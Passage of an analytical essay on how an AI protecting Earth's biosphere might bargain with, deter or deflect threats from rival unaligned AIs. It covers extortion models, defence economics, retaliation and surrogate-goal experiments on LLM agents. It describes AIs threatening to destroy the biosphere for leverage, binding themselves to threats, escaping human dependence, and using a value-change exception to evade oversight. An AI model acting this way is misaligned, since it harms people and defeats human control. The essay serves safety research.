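A rival pulling ahead by building more factories resembles the second case, which is encouraging for a protector that has waited too long. But Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its owners can reliably control it. The results therefore apply better to two countries with obedient AIs than to a country facing an AI that nobody controls.

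Acting early is hard because a small rival looks harmless. With yearly doubling, the protector has between six and seven years before a rival 1% of its size catches up. If industry doubled every six weeks, it would have nine months. By comparison, it took two years to get from the discovery of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol. Forethought calculates that a company with $1 trillion of equipment, doubling every month, would in nine months pass the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Its author would bet against such fast growth immediately after AI learns to do all human work, but has since come to think it more plausible.

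*Towards mutually assured cooperation* warns that people will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight. States that fear missing it may attack too soon, perhaps with nuclear weapons, which would harm the biosphere. The essay recommends a shared AI programme that many countries can inspect. Sytsma suggests watching how fast each side deploys AI and invests in hardware, rather than waiting for AI to reach a particular capability. This is quite practical for industry on Earth, because satellites can detect the heat from enough factories to warm the planet, although a rival could still hide a computer program.

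### Could the protector buy Earth?

Some rivals will be too strong to stop. The protector may still be able to persuade them to leave Earth alone by offering them a few extra galaxies. By sparing one planet, an AI that wants as many galaxies as possible gives up less than a billionth of what it could reach, so both would be better off with the trade.

However, how much the protector must offer depends on what the rival could win by refusing. In the example of two evenly matched sides, the rival expects half of everything if both race, so it should accept slightly more than half. But if the rival believes that the protector will never race, it can expect 67% by racing alone, and may ask for 67% to hold back. The difference is a sixth of the reachable universe, or more than 3 billion galaxies by Ord's count. For a rival with 1%, which could double its share by racing alone, the difference is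 about 200 million galaxies.

The protector gives up the least if both sides agree to slow down equally, so that neither gains on the other. It is more likely to get this bargain if the rival thinks it would race when provoked. A protector with an absolute rule against harming forests can't credibly threaten to race, so it may have to concede more or rely on enforcement.

Some rivals won't agree to spare Earth in exchange for resources elsewhere. A locust would have to give up the speed it cares about, and any very impatient AI would want a large return soon, before anyone owns a galaxy to offer. Early in the transition almost all industry is on Earth, so the protector would be asking the rival to give up most of its growth in return for a promise of resources in space. An AI that wanted Earth itself for a data centre would also refuse.

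Both sides also have to keep the bargain after their relative strength has changed. Suppose the rival accepts a tenth of the nearby stars and builds an industry there that outgrows the protector's. Only its promise would then give it a reason not to return and mine Earth. The protector could give the rival access to new star systems gradually, and only as long as Earth stays intact, but that works only until the rival is strong enough to take the remaining systems by itself. An equal slowdown on Earth, with inspectors from both sides, is easier to maintain because neither side gets stronger by honouring it, and each can start building again if the other cheats.

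## Can a rival gain by attacking or threatening the biosphere?

A rival with no use for Earth could still gain from the protector's goal of preserving it. The rival could threaten to destroy the biosphere unless the protector gave up some of its resources. It could also attack without demanding anything, to force the protector to spend resources on defence. The protector would have this disadvantage even if sparing the biosphere didn't slow its growth.

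### A threat that the majority can't copy

In one of Christiano's examples, an AI with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy the world unless the majority, which holds the other 99%, agrees to an even split. Agreeing would leave the majority with 50%, while refusing would leave it with nothing if the AI followed through. Agreeing is better for the majority even if the AI has only a 50% chance of following through, because the expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 49 it would give up by agreeing.

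The AI can gain 49% of the world and lose only 1%. If it is sure to follow through, the threat is worth making as long as the majority is less than 98% likely to refuse. The majority can't use the same strategy, because threatening to destroy the world for the AI's last 1% would risk 99% to gain 1%. That makes sense only if the AI is less than 1% likely to refuse. Nor can 99 separate human groups each demand half the world. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply here, because nobody in her model can shrink the prize.

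A threat against the biosphere alone is less risky for a rival that runs on machines, because the rival would survive carrying it out. But the protector would survive too, with its factories intact and no biosphere left to protect. The rival would then face a hostile majority with much less reason to hold back.

### What would the protector concede?

Let V be the value the protector puts on the biosphere, measured in percentage points of the world's resources. If the protector refuses a demand, the rival destroys the biosphere with probability p. If the protector pays, the rival breaks its word and destroys the biosphere anyway with probability q. Paying a demand D is better than refusing when

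D + qV < pV, or D < (p − q)V

| Value of the biosphere (V) | Chance of destruction after refusal (p) | Chance of destruction after payment (q) | Most the protector would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80 |

V can exceed 100, since some people would give up everything else they had to keep Earth alive. A rival with only a 50% chance of carrying out its threat could take most of their resources.

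The second row shows that a rival has to keep its promises if it wants its demands met. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes this point about ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data. Technology that helps AIs make binding promises could therefore help them extort as well as cooperate.

The rival has its own calculation to make. Suppose carrying out the threat costs it c, and the protector refuses with probability r. Its expected gain from making the threat is (1 − r)D − rpc, which is positive when

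r < D ÷ (D + pc)

If the rival demands 16, has an even chance of following through if refused, and would lose 4 by doing so, the threat is worth making unless the protector is at least 89% likely to refuse. If the rival would lose 40 by following through, a 44% chance of refusal is enough to make the threat not worth making. The less the rival would lose by attacking, the more likely the protector must be to refuse in order to deter the threat.

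Carrying out a threat would by itself leave the rival worse off, so the protector may doubt that the rival would do it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to overcome that doubt. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or be or seem irrational. An AI might find it easier than a person does to bind itself, for example by handing the decision to a simple program that it can't stop. The threat also doesn't have to hurt the protector more than the rival. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) rejects the common belief that only such threats are credible.

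### When does refusing work?

A protector that decides how to respond only after it is threatened will give in to any demand smaller than (p − q)V, and a rival that understands this will make such a demand. The protector can do better by deciding in advance never to give in. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains, a threatener who expects a refusal has no reason to threaten, and a victim who pays $10,000 may lose far more by attracting other threateners.

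Suppose every rival threatens a protector known to pay, and each demands 8. With V at 40, p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the protector loses an average of 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 12 per threat. A protector known to refuse loses an average of 0.5 × 40 = 20 per threat, so refusing is the better policy if fewer than 60% of rivals still threaten it. If rivals always carry out their threats when refused, that threshold falls to 30%.

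These averages are less reassuring when the protector can lose the asset only once. The policy may work against nine rivals and fail against a tenth that is reckless, has misjudged the protector, or committed itself to its threat before learning of the policy. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) illustrates the last danger with two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find any share below $80 unbearable will probably get $80, but two such agents facing each other will get nothing.

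The policy also has to be believable. Users who love the biosphere might order an aligned AI to give in as soon as the threat looked real, and a rival that knew this would ignore the policy. In 1991, Italy began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families so that they couldn't pay ransoms. Similarly, an AI's users could be prevented from overruling it, but humans would then lose control of the AI exactly when a mistake could destroy the biosphere. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the same tension in military deterrence, where a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, but a false alarm could then be disastrous.

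### Threats that look like trade

A protector that refused every demand would also refuse some good deals. Suppose two rivals each ask for 6 units to leave a forest alone. One could earn 5 by mining the ore underneath and will do so if it gets no better offer. The other has no use for the forest and would have to spend 2 to burn it down. The protector should consider the first rival's offer, because that rival would be giving up a profitable mine, but the second rival's demand is extortion.

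*Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes extortion from trade by considering what would have happened without the threat. In extortion, the victim ends up worse off than in that default by giving in, and the extorter ends up worse off than in the default by carrying out the threat. But *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* points out that once bargaining begins, the default is no longer an option, so the remaining payoffs may not show whether the offer is extortion or trade. For example, a rival with no use for a forest could draw up plans for a mine there and claim that it had always wanted the ore.

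An extorter could plausibly lie that it would gain from destroying the biosphere, because most unaligned AIs really would gain something from Earth's matter and energy. Refusing to concede doesn't deter a rival that would profit from attacking anyway. In the model, such a rival's cost c of carrying out the threat is negative, so it gains whether or not the protector concedes. A protector that mistook this rival for an extorter could lose Earth when a small concession might have saved it.

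### How hard would Earth be to defend?

A rival might attack without making any demand, to tie up the protector's resources. Whether this helps the rival depends on their relative size. Suppose the rival has 1 of the world's 100 units of resources, the protector has the other 99, and each unit used on attacks forces the protector to use 20 on defence. If the rival uses half a unit on attacks, the protector must use 10 units on defence. The protector then has about 10% less to invest in growth, but the rival has 50% less, so the rival falls further behind. The rival would gain relative to the protector only if each unit of attack required more than 99 units of defence. If the two were equally large, the rival would gain whenever defence required more resources than attack.

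Harassment is therefore a poor strategy for a small rival, but destroying the asset may still be feasible, because only one attack has to succeed. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Cutting the chance for each attempt to 0.1% lowers that to about 10%.

The biosphere would be harder to defend than people living in sealed habitats. The habitats could filter their air and be built far apart, so that damage to one spared the others. A thousand habitats of one square kilometre each would have a total area of 1,000 square kilometres to guard. Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, and damage can spread through its air and oceans. People could also retreat deeper underground, which would not be possible for a rainforest.

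Defenders may also have to follow rules that attackers ignore. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that an AI aligned with law-abiding people couldn't operate outside the law, even to stop a dangerous rival. If the law protected private factories from inspection, a defender might learn of an attack only after it had begun.

Research on human extinction gives some idea of how hard it would be to make Earth uninhabitable. RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are so adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They concluded that causing extinction would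 be immensely hard but not impossible. An AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and be able to carry on without humans. The team thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing.

These findings are fairly reassuring about human survival in the near future, but less so about the biosphere. The team set aside catastrophes that would not kill everyone. Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and people could move to the poles if everywhere else became too hot. Someone who wanted today's ecosystems to survive would have lost nearly everything long before then. A rival could therefore hold the biosphere hostage without being able to cause human extinction.

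The requirement that an AI want extinction also applies only to deliberate attacks. An industry that doubled often enough could overheat Earth even if the AI did not want extinction. The need for secrecy may not last, either. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that once people had lost control, an AI would not need to hurry, because it could take billions of years to carry out its plans.

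### Machines are exposed too

A rival that runs on computers also depends on fragile infrastructure and on human workers. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies nearly all the machines that print their finest patterns. Data centres are large, hot and easy to find, and most stop working soon after losing power. People still run the power stations, drive the trucks and repair the cables, so an AI that wrecked the biosphere today would lose the workers who keep it running. This is why RAND's fourth requirement is so demanding.

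The rival can reduce this exposure as its industry grows, because it doesn't care which factory survives. It can build spare chip plants, bury its power supply and store copies of itself in many places, since the data that make up an AI model fit on a few disks. The protector can do the same for its own machines, but it can't build a replacement for an ecosystem like the Amazon.

| Stage | The protector's exposure | The rival's exposure | Who is more exposed? |
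|---|---|---|---|
| People still run industry | The whole biosphere, though few actors could destroy it | Power grids, a few chip plants, human workers | Probably the rival |
| Robots run industry on Earth | The whole biosphere, close to the rival's factories | Factories and power plants, with more spares each year | Probably the protector |
| Both sides have large industries in space | The biosphere, still on one planet | Machines spread over many places | The protector, unless it controls the space around Earth |

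The middle stage looks the most dangerous, because the rival no longer needs people and the protector hasn't yet built enough outside Earth to keep most of its industry through a war on Earth. In the last stage, a protector with a large majority could surround Earth with defences and keep everyone else's machines at a distance. But it would be guarding one fixed target against attackers who could prepare anywhere.

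### Backups and retaliation

Backup habitats would weaken threats by reducing the protector's potential loss from an attack. If living copies of many ecosystems elsewhere cut that loss from 40 to 30, the most the protector would give up in the earlier example would fall from 16 to 12. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic applies this idea to farming by storing more than a million samples of crop seeds. In 2015, researchers withdrew some of them to replace a collection they could no longer reach because of the war in Syria.

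Backups have to be far from Earth, self-sufficient and ready before anyone makes a threat. Some sealed bottles of plants have lasted for decades, but Biosphere 2, which had to support people as well, needed extra oxygen within two years. Backups also do little for people who wouldn't accept a copy of the original reef. And if the backups held only people, they would remove most of the force of threats against human life but wouldn't weaken threats against nature.

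Deterrence would instead increase what the rival loses by attacking the biosphere. Suppose the protector will destroy 40 units of the rival's industry if it attacks. In the earlier example, the rival would lose only 4 units by following through, so its total loss rises to 44. The rival's threat then stops being worthwhile once the chance of refusal reaches 42%, down from 89%.

A threat to retaliate can deter an attack on the biosphere only if the protector can identify the attacker and reach something it values, and the attacker believes the protector will retaliate even when retaliation can no longer save anything. The first two conditions are easiest to meet early, while the rival depends on a few chip plants. Even then, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects people to shut it down may prefer a small chance of victory to certain defeat. A threat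 of destruction adds little to what that AI already expects to lose.

Retaliation also endangers the biosphere it is meant to protect, since a war between industries on Earth would damage it whoever won. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in a related arrangement, in which countries restrain one another's AI development through sabotage and deterrence.

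### Could threats target something worthless?

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that people give an AI so that threats will target that goal instead of something people care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

Suppose a rival would lose 4 units of its own resources by destroying the biosphere. The protector's AI adopts the goal of stopping the rival from burning 4 units of its own resources, and cares about this as much as it cares about the biosphere. The rival can now threaten to burn its resources instead, and the AI is as likely to give in as it would be to a threat against the biosphere. If the AI refuses and the rival follows through, the rival loses 4 units and the biosphere is unharmed.

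Suppose the rival threatens the biosphere, which the AI values at 40, and demands 8. The AI refuses 30% of the time, and the rival carries out its threat after half of those refusals. On average, the AI loses 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 6 from carried-out threats and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 from giving in. The surrogate goal removes the first loss but not the second.

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, sets several conditions for a surrogate goal. It mustn't distort the AI's ordinary behaviour, so he suggests preventing something that almost never happens by itself, such as the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The rival has to believe that the AI cares about the new goal. The goal should also make threats neither more nor less attractive, because the protector would face more threats if they became more attractive, and rivals might punish it for adopting the goal, by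 attacking the biosphere, if they became less so.

The last condition is hard to meet because the protector doesn't know how much the rival would lose by carrying out a threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much carrying out each threat would damage its reputation or provoke third parties. Many third parties might turn against an AI that killed the forests, but few would object if it burned its own steel. The rival would then lose less by carrying out threats against the surrogate, and more rivals might make them.

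Surrogate goals may also protect the biosphere less well when several AIs care about it. Baumann imagines a woman whose relatives also want her to live. If she and her relatives each adopt a different surrogate goal, someone who wants to pressure the whole family at once may go back to threatening her life. Likewise, a threat against the biosphere puts pressure on everyone who cares about it, while a threat against one AI's surrogate goal affects only that AI. To avoid this problem, the AIs' owners would have to agree on a common surrogate goal, but each might be tempted to choose a different one to receive fewer threats.

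Surrogate goals also work only against true threats, in which a rival demands something and does harm if refused. A rival that wants the ore under a forest gains by digging it up and would lose by burning its own steel instead, so it has no reason to switch to the substitute. A rival that attacks to weaken the protector makes no demand, so its attack isn't a threat in this sense either.

There is some evidence that AI systems can adopt such goals. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens to spend money on harming an AI agent's user, each with an equally costly variant in which the threatener would burn the money instead. They wanted the agent to give in equally often to both. Explaining the idea to the model worked poorly. Training it further on the desired responses worked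 much better, as did splitting the task into three separate requests, in which the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into the equivalent threat to harm the user, and responded to the translation without seeing the original.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed the agents' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. But the agents could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A threat to the biosphere would involve many parties and many possible responses. The experiments also tested only the target of the threats, so they don't show that a rival would switch to threatening the surrogate.

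A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off however they would have bargained before. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which each side can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players agree in advance to replace every payoff with one halfway between it and 5, so that mutual daring gives each −2. They do this by letting the result of a symbolic game determine their real actions and their payments to each other. Each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, so they can agree to the change without guessing who would have won.

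Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if the players can also sell an outsider a contract tied to the result, such improvements exist in nearly every game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. Extortion usually qualifies, because both sides lose when the rival carries out the threat. But the players must make binding agreements before they play, and a rival that had already committed to its threat might see no reason to sign one.

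Making conflict less harmful could also make the parties bolder. In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A protector whose forests were no longer at stake might refuse more demands. A rival who expected this might reject the surrogate goal and keep threatening the forests. The protector would have to show that its AI bargained no harder than it would without the surrogate goal.

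The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. It also warns that developers could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting one. If they forbade the AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. The exception would have to be narrow, because an unaligned AI could use it as an excuse to change its values whenever it lost contact with people.
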